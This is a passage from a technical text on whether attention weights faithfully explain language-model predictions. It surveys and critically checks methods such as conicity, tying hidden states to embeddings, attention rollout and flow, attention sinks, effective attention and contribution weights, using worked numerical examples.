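A complete ranking of the tokens generally depends on the explanation method, since even exact calculations on four tokens give different orders, but a claim about a particular token can be independent of the method. In model A, "brilliant" has the largest effect under the gradient, removal and Shapley values, and the effect is positive each time. One can state this without naming a method, which isn't possible for "plot". Model B allows no comparable claim because the gradient ranks "plot" first and removal ranks "brilliant" first, though both effects are tiny.

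Agreement between methods is better evidence when they don't share an input. Attention, attention times gradient, and Eggen and colleagues' Shapley values all use the attention weights, so they should agree to some extent whatever the model does. Leave-one-out on the input text doesn't use the weights. If it also picks out the word with the highest attention weight, that is a much stronger reason to believe the word mattered.

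For an attention heatmap from an existing model, it makes sense to compare the few most attended words, rather than the whole ranking, with the results of leave-one-out and one gradient method. The comparison should report the sign and size of each effect and what replaced the removed words.

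## Checking whether a hidden state still stands for its token

An attention weight multiplies the hidden state at a position, but a heatmap colours the word at that position. This is valid only if the hidden state still mostly represents that word. The condition fails for model B on "the plot was brilliant", where the high token scores of "the" and "was" can only come from "brilliant".

### How every position comes to hold the verdict

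In a bidirectional LSTM, the right-to-left half processes "brilliant" first. If its gates keep 98% of the stored content at each step, 94% is left when it reaches "the" three steps later. The final layer can then get the sentiment from any of the four states.

Ordinary training doesn't require a hidden state to represent its own token. The loss depends on the weighted sum of the hidden states, which can produce the right prediction whether one position encodes the label or all of them do. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, add that training doesn't push a classifier to retain information about words that don't affect the label, so the state at "the" may contain little information about "the". They suspect that this is why attention did so badly in Jain and Wallace's tests.

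In a transformer, only the first layer's attention weights apply to unmixed token vectors. After that layer, each position holds its own vector plus a weighted average of the others' values, and the next layer attends to these mixtures. An encoder such as BERT combines information from both earlier and later positions. In a model that generates text, a mask blocks attention to later positions, so model B's pattern can't arise before the decisive word, but any position after that word can encode the prediction.

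### Similar states and similar scores

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measure the problem by how alike the hidden states are. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each of the $m$ hidden states and their mean $\bar h$:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\cos(h_t,\bar h)$$

A conicity near 1 means that the states lie in a narrow cone, so any weighted average of them points in nearly the same direction and the choice of weights hardly matters. Conicity needs a baseline because even $m$ equal-length vectors at right angles to one another have a conicity of $1/\sqrt m$, which is 0.5 for four tokens and about 0.02 for a long hospital summary. Vectors with random directions had a conicity of 0.25 on SST and 0.02 on Diabetes, compared with 0.68 and 0.61 for the states of an ordinary LSTM. Across all the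 data sets, the LSTM's conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77.

However, conicity depends on all components of the hidden states, while the output depends only on their components along $\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ has length 1 and each state in model B also has a component of length 10 in a direction of its own. Conicity is then 0.52, close to the 0.50 of perpendicular vectors, but the token scores are as similar as before and shuffling the weights still barely changes the output. If the states in model A share one component of length 10 at right angles to $\theta$, conicity is 0.99, even though the output depends heavily on "brilliant".

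For a classifier with one attention layer, it is safer to look at the token scores themselves. Tutek and Šnajder pass each hidden state through the final layer alone, which gives the prediction the model would make if all its attention were on that position. In model A these probabilities are 0.50, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.95, averaging 0.61. In model B they are all between 0.85 and 0.87. In one SST sentence, most positions in an ordinary LSTM gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence, much as in model B.

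Averaged over positions in correctly classified texts, the probability was 0.71 on SST, 0.89 on AG News and 0.57 on Anemia. The Anemia average is hard to interpret, though it looks reassuring, because it would also result if 15% of the positions gave 0.95 and the rest gave 0.5. In a summary of 1,927 tokens, that 15% is about 290 positions with a confident prediction.

### Recovering the token in BERT

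Token scores show where the verdict is, but not which words a hidden state contains. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined this in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, using a pre-trained 12-layer BERT and 408 texts averaging 58 tokens. They trained a map from each layer's hidden states back to the input vectors, then checked whether the input vector in the same text nearest to the map's output was the one at that position. At the last layer, a linear map still identified 93% of the tokens, compared with about 2% for random guessing.

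The information changes form from layer to layer. Without a trained map, the lookup worked well up to layer 4, after which its accuracy declined steadily. A map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12. The test is fairly easy, because the map only has to choose among the tokens in the text, and the input vectors include position information that could help. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains the result, since earlier work found that BERT loses much of the position information after layer 3.

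They then measured how much of each state comes from its own token. They took the gradient of the hidden state at position $j$ with respect to each input vector $x_i$ and divided its norm by the total over all inputs:

$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\lVert \partial h_j/\partial x_i\rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h_j/\partial x_k\rVert}$$

A token contributed a median of 30.6% to its own hidden state after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the first three layers, every token was the largest contributor to its own state. By the sixth layer, 18% of tokens no longer were, and in the last two layers that share was 30%. Most of the remaining contribution came from nearby words, though distant words contributed more in later layers.

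The 93% recovery rate shows that a hidden state usually reveals which word its position belongs to, but the reader of a heatmap already knows that. The reader needs to know whether the information that the weight lets through comes from that word, and by the gradient measure most of it comes from other words. The word's own contribution of 10.7% is still about six times an equal share among 58 tokens, and gradients measure sensitivity to small changes, which is not quite the same as content.

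### Token identity in current language models

Recent work on larger models confirms that tokens remain recoverable from hidden states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, under standard random initialisation and training, two different prompts lead to different hidden states at the last token with probability one. Its algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt from the hidden states at all positions of one layer, working from left to right and trying candidate tokens until the model reproduces the observed state at each position. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 without an error.

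This doesn't justify reading the heatmap as a token-level explanation. By the same theorem, the last state differs between any two prompts, even if they differ only in their first word. A state therefore identifies every token up to its position, not only its own. The differences can also be tiny. In the first layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the closest pair of prompts in the sample was 0.001 apart. A computer can detect that difference, but this doesn't show that it affects the output.

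Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, training a linear probe on each layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and several embedding models to identify the input token from the whole vocabulary. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle of the network, then partly recovered before falling again near the end. So the link between state and token doesn't weaken steadily with depth, and heatmaps from the middle layers need the most caution.

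Even in these middle layers, the words still shape the states. This is where the models were most likely to place a sentence closer to one that shared its words than to a paraphrase. A probe's failure therefore shows only that a linear map can't find the token, which may still influence the state. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) looks at which input embeddings are nearest to each state, and concludes that states from layer 8 on can't be interpreted in terms of input embeddings. That conclusion needs the same caution, because BERT's states also drifted away from their embeddings, yet a learned map could still recover most tokens.

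### Training recurrent models with more varied states

If mixing is the problem, one can try to train it away. Mohankumar and colleagues do this in two ways. Their orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new hidden state $\hat h_t$ the part that points along the sum of the earlier ones, $\bar h_t=\sum_{i<t}h_i$:

$$h_t = \hat h_t - \frac{\hat h_t\cdot\bar h_t}{\bar h_t\cdot\bar h_t}\,\bar h_t$$

Their diversity LSTM keeps the usual architecture but adds conicity, multiplied by a constant of 0.1 to 0.5, to the training loss. The table gives accuracy in percent, with conicity in brackets. The last column is for a model with attention but no mixing.

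| Data set | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | No mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8 (0.68) | 80.0 (0.20) | 80.1 (0.28) | 80.1 |
| IMDb | 89.5 (0.69) | 88.5 (0.08) | 88.7 (0.18) | 88.3 |
| Yelp | 95.6 (0.53) | 95.4 (0.06) | 96.0 (0.18) | 92.9 |
| Diabetes | 92.3 (0.61) | 92.0 (0.08) | 87.1 (0.12) | 85.4 |
| SNLI | 78.2 (0.56) | 77.0 (0.12) | 76.5 (0.27) | 75.4 |
| bAbI, task 1 | 99.1 (0.56) | 100.0 (0.07) | 99.9 (0.22) | 42.0 |
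| CNN | 63.1 (0.45) | 58.2 (0.06) | 54.3 (0.07) | 37.4 |

The modified LSTMs usually lose a point or two of accuracy, but on CNN the diversity LSTM loses 4.9 points and the orthogonal one loses 8.8. On SST and IMDb, the model without mixing (last column) is about as accurate as the modified LSTMs, and each of its hidden states depends on its own token by design, so someone who wants a readable sentiment classifier could use it instead. The modified LSTMs are worth the effort on bAbI, where the model without mixing fails and they keep the benefit of context.

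Attention weights had much more influence in the modified models. Shuffling them changed the predictions considerably, whereas the ordinary LSTM's predictions hardly changed on several data sets. Removing hidden states in order of attention also flipped the decision much sooner. Question answering was an exception, because the ordinary LSTM's decisions already flipped quickly. That model tended to attend to the answer, which usually appears in the passage, and couldn't give it once the states at those words were removed. In paraphrase detection, flips took longer even in the modified models, as one would expect when the decision depends on the whole sentence.

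The diversity LSTM's heatmaps also looked more sensible. On Yelp, punctuation makes up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the ordinary LSTM's attention, compared with 3.1% of the diversity LSTM's. Fifteen computer science graduates compared the two models' heatmaps for 200 texts from each of four data sets, with three people judging each text. They preferred the diversity LSTM's heatmap for 72.3% of Yelp reviews, 62.2% of SNLI pairs, 88.4% of Quora question pairs and 99.0% of stories from bAbI's first task. These judgements concern plausibility. The near-unanimous result on bAbI comes from question answering, where the removal test had found little wrong with the ordinary model.

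### Tying each state to its word

Tutek and Šnajder work on the link between state and token directly. They compared several changes to a bidirectional LSTM:

- Concatenation appends the token's embedding $e_t$ to its hidden state, and a residual connection adds the two together.
- Tying adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to the average of $\lVert h_t-e_t\rVert^2$, so that each state stays close to its embedding.
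- Masked-word training hides 15% of the tokens and makes the LSTM predict them from the hidden states at their positions, alongside the classification task.

The table gives F1 in percent, averaged over five runs with additive attention. The brackets show how many points F1 fell when the trained weights were shuffled.

| Data set | Ordinary | Concatenation | Tying | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
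| SST | 84.2 (5.0) | 83.7 (4.7) | 83.5 (18.0) | 82.8 (15.6) |
| AG News | 95.9 (3.9) | 95.9 (2.6) | 95.0 (14.6) | 95.2 (6.6) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (14.1) | 91.3 (28.2) | 91.4 (43.2) | 91.5 (66.0) |
| IMDb | 88.3 (13.4) | 88.3 (14.0) | 87.1 (43.3) | 87.5 (26.5) |
| Anemia | 92.4 (22.4) | 92.8 (22.2) | 91.3 (27.6) | 89.7 (37.7) |

Tying lowers F1 by at most 1.2 points and makes the predictions depend much more on where the attention weights fall. On SST, it also lowers the average probability predicted from single positions from 0.71 to 0.59, so predictions for neutral words stay closer to neutral. Masked-word training works less consistently and lowers F1 by 2.7 points on Anemia.

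Concatenation preserves every embedding perfectly, but it makes the model more sensitive to shuffling only on 20 Newsgroups. The residual connection behaved similarly, even though it raised the estimated mutual information between embeddings and hidden states on SST from 2.3 to 5.1, slightly above the 4.9 for tying. The hidden state must therefore keep its token and also contain less of everything else. Tying achieves this by penalising any departure from the embedding.

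*TIDE* (2026) proposes a transformer architecture that gives every layer direct access to the token's identity instead of supplying it only at the start. The design is meant to help with rare tokens and with contexts that the model fails to distinguish. The added signal may make a position's own token easier to recover in deeper layers, but it doesn't remove what attention has brought in from other positions.

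Large losses after shuffling, like those in the equal-weights test, don't show that any single heatmap is reliable. On Diabetes, every change to the weights reduced F1 to zero in every model, including the ordinary one. Tutek and Šnajder call their remedies "by no means" foolproof and note that most of the data sets lack human annotations of the relevant words. The remedies may also be less effective in deeper models. With three LSTM layers instead of one, shuffling lowered the ordinary IMDb model's score by only 1.4 points, and the tied model's drop shrank from 43.3 points to 21.3.

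### Sparse attention in language models

Recent attempts on language models mostly restrict the routes by which tokens mix. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) start from a trained model and multiply each attention weight by a gate of 0 or 1. The chance that a gate is open depends on the same queries and keys as the weight. They then train the model further to minimise the expected number of open gates while keeping next-token prediction loss below a set limit.

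After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo used 0.44%. For GPT-2, on texts of 64 tokens, that is about five connections per head if the percentage excludes pairs that the decoder's mask already rules out, or about nine if it includes them. On a task of copying a letter sequence, nine heads accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original model.

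A closed gate is much easier to interpret than a small weight because nothing passes through a closed gate, while a long vector can offset a small weight, as in one of Pruthi and colleagues' models. But an open gate lets through a hidden state that may contain information from other tokens, mixed in by earlier layers. Draye and colleagues count connections and don't measure how much of each state comes from its own token, so their results show simpler routes but don't show that the states are less mixed. They also warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

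The method makes the models slightly less accurate. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, against 3.48 originally, and 2.29 for OLMo, against 2.25. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, therefore rises by about 2% and 4%. A stricter limit on the loss slows training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune a trained language model as the method's main limitation. People who have access only to a model's outputs therefore can't use the method.

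### Clearer reasons, but whose?

All of these methods train another model or change the existing one, so the new heatmap describes the resulting model and doesn't reveal the original model's reasons. Two models with similar accuracy can still make different predictions. On SST, the ordinary LSTM classifies 81.8% of sentences correctly and the diversity LSTM 80.0%, so they could disagree on anywhere from 2% to 38% of sentences. Even where they agree, the ordinary model may rely on an overall judgment spread across the whole sentence while the new one relies on a single adjective, which is the kind of difference the training was meant to produce.

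Sparse post-training more plausibly preserves continuity with the original model, because it starts from that model's parameters. Draye and colleagues also found it helpful to penalise departures from the original model's predicted probabilities. Still, even if the sparse model can do with nine heads a computation that the dense model spreads over 61, the other 52 may still have contributed to it in the original.

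A team that can accept the loss in accuracy should therefore deploy the retrained model, so that the heatmaps describe the model that makes the decisions. Explaining a decision the old model has already made requires testing the old model. If it has a single attention layer, the first step is to check the token scores. In a deeper model, one can replace the highlighted word with a neutral one, recompute the hidden states and measure how much the states at other positions change. If they change about as much as the state at the replaced word's position, the heatmap can't show which word the prediction depends on.

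## Turning many heads and layers into one score per token

A six-layer, eight-head transformer encoder produces 768 attention weights for the four-token sentence "the plot was brilliant". Reducing them to one score per token takes several decisions, and each can change which word scores highest.

### Choosing a position, a layer and a way to combine heads

Each row of a head's attention matrix contains the weights that one query position assigns to all the tokens. For a classifier that predicts from a special token, one reads that token's row, as Lopardo and colleagues do. For a model that generates text, one reads the last position's row, because the model predicts the next token from that position. The other rows matter in earlier layers because they determine the hidden states that the last layer averages.

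Some studies use the columns instead and average the weight a token receives from every position that can attend to it. In a text generator, this favours early tokens. If four tokens attend equally to everything the mask allows, the first token receives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, an average of 0.52. The last token receives weight only from itself, so its average is 0.25.

The choice of layer can matter even more. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a transformer with six layers of eight heads to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural, which it did with 96% accuracy. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the right answer depends on "key". They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" token and compared the effect on the probability of the correct answer with the special token's attention, averaged over heads.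 Spearman's rank correlation, which like Kendall's τ runs from −1 to 1, was 0.69 for the first layer and 0.10, −0.11, −0.09, 0.20 and 0.29 for the next five. A heatmap from this model's first layer is therefore a fair guide to which words matter, but one from the third or fourth layer is useless.

Researchers usually combine heads by taking the mean or maximum of their weights for each token. Suppose one head gives three tokens weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and two other heads each give them 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40. The means are 0.33, 0.38 and 0.28, so the second token ranks highest. The maxima are 0.90, 0.55 and 0.40, so the first token ranks highest. The mean favours tokens that many heads attend to, while the maximum favours tokens that any single head weights heavily. Neither accounts for how much each head affects the output, so Fernandes and colleagues learned a coefficient for each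 head instead.

### Attention rollout

Attention in the later layers applies to hidden states that already mix several words. Abnar and Zuidema's first remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input:

1. Average the heads in each layer $l$ to get one matrix $W_l$.
2. Account for the residual connection, which carries each position's own state forward, by computing $A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.
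3. Multiply the matrices from the last layer down to the first: $R = A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$.
4. Read the row of $R$ for the position that makes the prediction.

Take two tokens and two layers with the weights

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding half the identity to half of each matrix and multiplying gives

$$A_2A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.05&0.95\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.725&0.275\\0.235&0.765\end{pmatrix}$$

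Judged by the last layer alone, position 1 draws equally on both tokens, but rollout gives token 1 a share of 0.725. Of this, 0.675 (0.75 × 0.9) stays at position 1 in both layers, and 0.05 (0.25 × 0.2) moves to position 2 in the first layer and returns in the second.

The result depends heavily on assuming that the residual connection and the attention output contribute equally. If the residual connection supplied 80% of each state, the same weights would give token 1 a share of 0.872. Rollout also ignores the value vectors and the small network after each attention step.

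Abnar and Zuidema developed rollout for encoders and warn that in a decoder it is biased towards the first tokens. A decoder with two tokens and uniform attention shows how strong the bias can be. The first token can attend only to itself, and the second splits its attention equally between the two. With the residual connection, the second position therefore keeps 0.75 of its own content per layer. After 12 layers it keeps $0.75^{12}$, or 3%, and rollout assigns the other 97% to the first token, even though the second position's attention was split equally in every layer.

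### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's second method treats the same matrices as a network of pipes, where each weight is a pipe's capacity. A token's score is the maximum flow the network can carry between that token and the position that makes the prediction. The flow along a single path can't exceed the smallest weight on that path, whereas rollout multiplies the path's weights together.

In the two-token example, two routes lead from position 1 in the last layer to input token 1. The route through position 1 has capacities of 0.75 and 0.9, so it carries 0.75. The route through position 2 has capacities of 0.25 and 0.2, so it carries 0.2. Token 1 therefore scores 0.95. The same calculation gives token 2 a score of 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35. The scores add up to more than 1 because each is calculated separately, with the full capacity of every connection available.

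Flow is also much slower to compute. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the length of a text makes it 16 times slower. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) extends flow to decoders and divides each token's flow by a factor that depends on its position, chosen so that all tokens would get the same score if all the attention weights were equal.

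The table gives the average rank correlations that Abnar and Zuidema report. The first two rows cover 2,000 sentences from the verb task. The last row uses a DistilBERT classifier on 100 film-review sentences from SST-2.

| Compared with | Raw, first layer | Raw, last layer | Rollout, last layer | Flow, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing one token | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
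| Gradients, DistilBERT | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

For the verb model, both methods clearly improve on raw attention from the last layer, the comparison that Abnar and Zuidema emphasise. But raw attention from the first layer does almost as well as rollout on both measures, and it requires no multiplication. For DistilBERT, every correlation is close to zero.

The correlations are also sensitive to a single token. In the first layer, rollout differs from raw attention only in the added identity matrix, which halves every weight in the special token's row and adds 0.5 to the special token's own weight. This can't change how the words rank against each other, yet the correlation with replacement falls from 0.69 to 0.32. The drop apparently comes only from the change in the special token's rank, which is irrelevant to someone reading a heatmap.

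### Flows as Shapley values

A theoretical argument also supports flow. In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) set up a game whose players are the tokens in one layer. The payoff of a coalition is the amount of flow that passes through its members. They calculate the flow once, on the whole network, so a token adds its own flow to a coalition whichever tokens are already in it. Its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all orders in which the tokens can join, therefore equals its flow.

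They argue that raw weights can't be Shapley values of any game unless all tokens receive equal attention. When a token is absent, the remaining tokens share its weight, so the total stays the same. They extend the argument to rollout and prove separately that leave-one-out scores aren't Shapley values except in degenerate cases.

Metzger and colleagues dispute the proof that attention flows are Shapley values. Tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity in later layers, even if nothing connects them directly. In their example, a position attends to two tokens with a weight of 0.5 each, but the next layer attends to that position with only 0.5. The two tokens together can therefore send no more than either could alone. Whichever token joins first adds 0.5 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each token 0.25. A maximum-flow algorithm may instead send everything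 through one of them and score them 0.5 and 0, which violates the rule that interchangeable players receive equal shares.

Their own version avoids this by computing a separate flow for each token and defining a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. They call the resulting proof trivial, and it is, because any scores are the Shapley values of the game in which a coalition's payoff is the sum of its members' scores. Raw attention weights would also be Shapley values if a token's absence removed only its own weight. The contrast between raw weights and flows therefore depends on how one treats absent tokens.

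Even if the theorem holds, it doesn't make flows faithful, because the payoff is flow, not the model's output. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that the payoff doesn't reflect whether the prediction is correct, but say it reflects the model's confidence. That can't be right for a single output position. The position's incoming weights sum to 1, so the total flow into it can't exceed 1, and the shares that rollout computes give a flow of exactly 1. The total is therefore 1 whether the model is 51% or 99% confident. The token scores of models A and B don't enter the calculation either, so any score based on weights alone must be the same for both.

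Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also suggest using flow to tell when the model has extracted all the information a token contains about the label. This would be the case if the token has some flow in one layer and none in the next. But a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so this doesn't happen in an encoder.

### Large weights on small vectors

Within a single layer, a large weight on a short value vector adds little, just as very long vectors made up for tiny weights in one of Pruthi and colleagues' models. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the length of what each token actually adds:

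$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert, \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ is the head's output matrix.

Across 992 Wikipedia passages, vector lengths within a BERT head typically varied by about 22% around their average. The raw weight is therefore a tolerable approximation for most words, but not for the separator that BERT inserts between passages. This token often has very large weights, but the rank correlation between its weight and the length of its vector is −0.69, so the two largely cancel out. The correlation is −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary words.

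BERT also gives frequent words shorter vectors. A word's rarity has a rank correlation of 0.75 with its vector length, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. A heatmap of raw weights therefore doesn't show one of the ways BERT discounts words like "the".

Kobayashi and colleagues tested their measure on a German-to-English translation model and extracted more accurate word alignments from the lengths than from the weights. The alignments also depended on the layer. In one example, where the decoder reads "a" and must produce "student", early layers align with the German "ein" and later ones with "Schüler". Averaging all the layers therefore mixes the alignment for the word the model has just written with the alignment for the word it is about to write.

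### Attention sinks

The separator in BERT is an early example of an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention while contributing little. In current language models, the sink is usually the first token. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) measured its share over all layers and heads of three Llama models in *Contribution Weights*. Their contribution measure also accounts for the direction of each vector.

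| Model | Attention | Attention × vector length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 63.2% | 14.7% | 24.3% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 70.8% | 15.9% | 14.2% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 70.8% | 15.9% | 14.2% |

The last two rows are identical, which may be a copying error. If the figures are right, the first token takes about 70% of the attention and supplies 14% of the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone write that accounting for direction reduces the first token's share further than accounting for length alone, but in the smallest model it raises the share from 14.7% to 24.3%.

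The attention sink is usually explained by the softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to 1 even if nothing in the text is relevant to that head. The first token is visible from every position, and if its value vector is short, the head can put most of its weight there and leave the hidden state nearly unchanged.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that the sink also cancels a drift in a shared direction, which builds up from many small weights on irrelevant tokens. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the sink's value vector points somewhat away from those of the other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2, while the others have a cosine of about +0.2 with one another. This cancellation would also explain why a head's output is smallest at a sink weight below 1. For example, if the sink's vector is half as long as the average of the others and has a cosine of −0.2 with that average, the output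 is smallest when the sink receives 76% of the weight. The output is then 0.41 times as long as the average vector, compared with 0.5 times when the sink receives all the weight.

To test whether the sink affects the model's predictions, they shrank its value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30. Perplexity rose steadily on 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens each, so the model depends on this vector even though it is short. But the experiment changes only the vector's length, so it can't show that its direction matters. Shrinking a constant vector that later layers had adapted to in training would produce the same result.

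A sink is easy to remove from a heatmap, but it is safer to average the heads first. Suppose one head gives the sink 0.95, word P 0.04 and word Q 0.01, and another gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. Averaging the heads and then dropping the sink puts Q ahead, by 0.255 to 0.22. Dropping the sink first and rescaling each head to sum to 1 puts P ahead, by 0.62 to 0.38, because the nearly idle first head then counts as much as the second.

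### Different weights with the same output

Different attention weights can produce the same output, and short vectors are only one case of this problem. In models A and B, it can happen because the final layer reduces everything to one number. Brunner and colleagues show that it can also happen much earlier, in the vector a transformer head passes on, in which case the choice of weights makes no difference to the rest of the network.

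Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the tokens' value vectors after the output matrix, and $a$ the row of attention weights. The head's output is $aT$. Take four tokens and vectors of length 2:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{aligned}(0.10,\;0.20,\;0.30,\;0.40)\,T&=(0.4,\;0.5)\\(0.35,\;0.45,\;0.05,\;0.15)\,T&=(0.4,\;0.5)\end{aligned}$$

The first set of weights is largest on token 4 and the second on token 2, but the outputs are identical. The difference between the two sets is a multiple of (1, 1, −1, −1), and that vector times $T$ is zero. Such vectors form the null space of $T$, which has dimension at least $n-d_v$ for $n$ tokens and value vectors of length $d_v$. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 can remove one dimension, so alternatives generally exist whenever $n > d_v + 1$. In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 free directions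 in each row of attention weights.

Brunner and colleagues' effective attention removes the part of the weights that lies in the null space. In the example, both sets of weights reduce to (0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0), where token 4 gets zero because its value vector is zero. In BERT, effective and raw attention were the same for texts of up to 64 tokens and grew less alike as the texts got longer. Raw attention's peak on the separator in the middle layers disappeared in effective attention, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that the separator's vectors are short.

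Effective weights can be negative and needn't sum to 1. With the same $T$, the weights (0.80, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10) become (0.53, −0.22, 0.32, 0). Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, object that people can't interpret negative mixtures. Their alternative, efficient attention, removes only the part of the weights that affects neither the output nor the sum of the weights. They claim to prove that the result is never negative, but $T$ provides a counterexample. Efficient attention changes the weights (0.01, 0.01, 0.97, 0.01) to (0.25, 0.25, 0.73, −0.23), which sum to 1 and give the same output.

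Brunner and colleagues had considered this variant but thought its interpretation was unclear. The example supports their concern, because efficient attention is (0.20, 0.30, 0.20, 0.30) for both of the original sets of weights, and a token with a zero vector therefore ties for the highest score.

How much the null space matters depends on which alternative weights are allowed. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) allows only weights that the head could compute from its queries and keys, which rules out many alternatives. If the keys have length 64 and stay fixed, changing the query can shift the attention scores in at most 64 independent directions, however long the text is. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly objected that Jain and Wallace's substitute weights need not be ones the model could compute.

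### Contribution Weights

Cunningham and Muça Cirone's measure combines a token's weight with both the length and the direction of its value vector. If $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector after the output matrix and $o_i$ is the output at position $i$, the contribution weight is

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2}=\alpha_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cdot\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

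The score for token $j$ is the share of the output $o_i$ that comes from that token, measured along the direction of $o_i$. The shares sum to 1, and a token whose contribution points against the output has a negative share. In a layer with several heads, $o_i$ is the sum of the heads' outputs, so a head that contributes little to the layer's output also adds little to its tokens' scores.

The table applies each correction to the two sets of weights from the small matrix.

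| Score | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.05, 0.15 |
| Attention × vector length | 0.10, 0.20, 0.42, 0 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.07, 0 |
| Contribution weight | 0.10, 0.24, 0.66, 0 | 0.34, 0.55, 0.11, 0 |
| Effective attention | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0 |
| Efficient attention | 0.20, 0.30, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.20, 0.30 |

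Contribution weights solve the zero-vector problem but not the null-space problem. They rank token 3 first for one set of attention weights and token 2 first for the other, although the head outputs the same vector in both cases. This is defensible, since the head actually computed only one of the two sets.

The main experiment tests four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek) on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Cunningham and Muça Cirone score each token in each head by the average attention it receives from its own and all later positions. They then remove the highest-scoring tokens by setting their value vectors to zero in every layer, and measure the rise in perplexity. A second version removes the lowest-scoring tokens, which should leave perplexity almost unchanged if the scores are good.

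Contribution weights performed best in both versions, for every model and at every removal rate. Raw attention was worst, and multiplying it by vector length helped. Dividing by the length of the layer's output helped a little more, and including direction produced the largest gain. Cunningham and Muça Cirone show the margins only as curves, which give the order but not reliable numbers. In a further test on Llama 3.1, removing tokens with low contribution weights preserved accuracy on multiple-choice and reading questions at higher removal rates than using the other scores did.

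The design favours contribution weights, partly because setting a value vector to zero removes $\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j$, the quantity they measure. It also leaves the remaining weights unscaled, which makes a large difference in model B. Setting the value at "brilliant" to zero lowers the sum from 1.862 to 0.740 and the probability from 0.866 to 0.677. Removing the same hidden state and rescaling the other weights, as Serrano and Smith do, leaves the probability at 0.864. The contribution weight of "brilliant" in B is 0.60, which agrees with the first result but not the second.

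The exclusion of sinks matters most. Cunningham and Muça Cirone protected sinks from removal to measure the influence of meaningful tokens. When they allowed sinks to be removed, deleting the most attended tokens made the models collapse immediately. By the experiment's standard, a larger rise in perplexity means a more faithful score, so this result favors raw attention, although they regard it as a failure. The tokens with the most raw attention were ones the models can't do without. Excluding sinks is reasonable for someone who wants to know which words of a problem matter, but the claim that contribution weights are more faithful holds only when sinks are excluded.

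The advantage was also smaller when they chose tokens by a single threshold for the whole network instead of one per layer. This suggests contribution weights from different layers aren't on a common scale, which is a problem for anyone who wants to add them into one heatmap.

### Which corrections ablation supports

The corrections differ in what their authors checked them against.

| Correction | Effect of removing or replacing something | Other comparisons |
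|---|---|---|
| Rollout and flow | Replacing input tokens: better than raw attention from the last layer, level with the first | Gradients |
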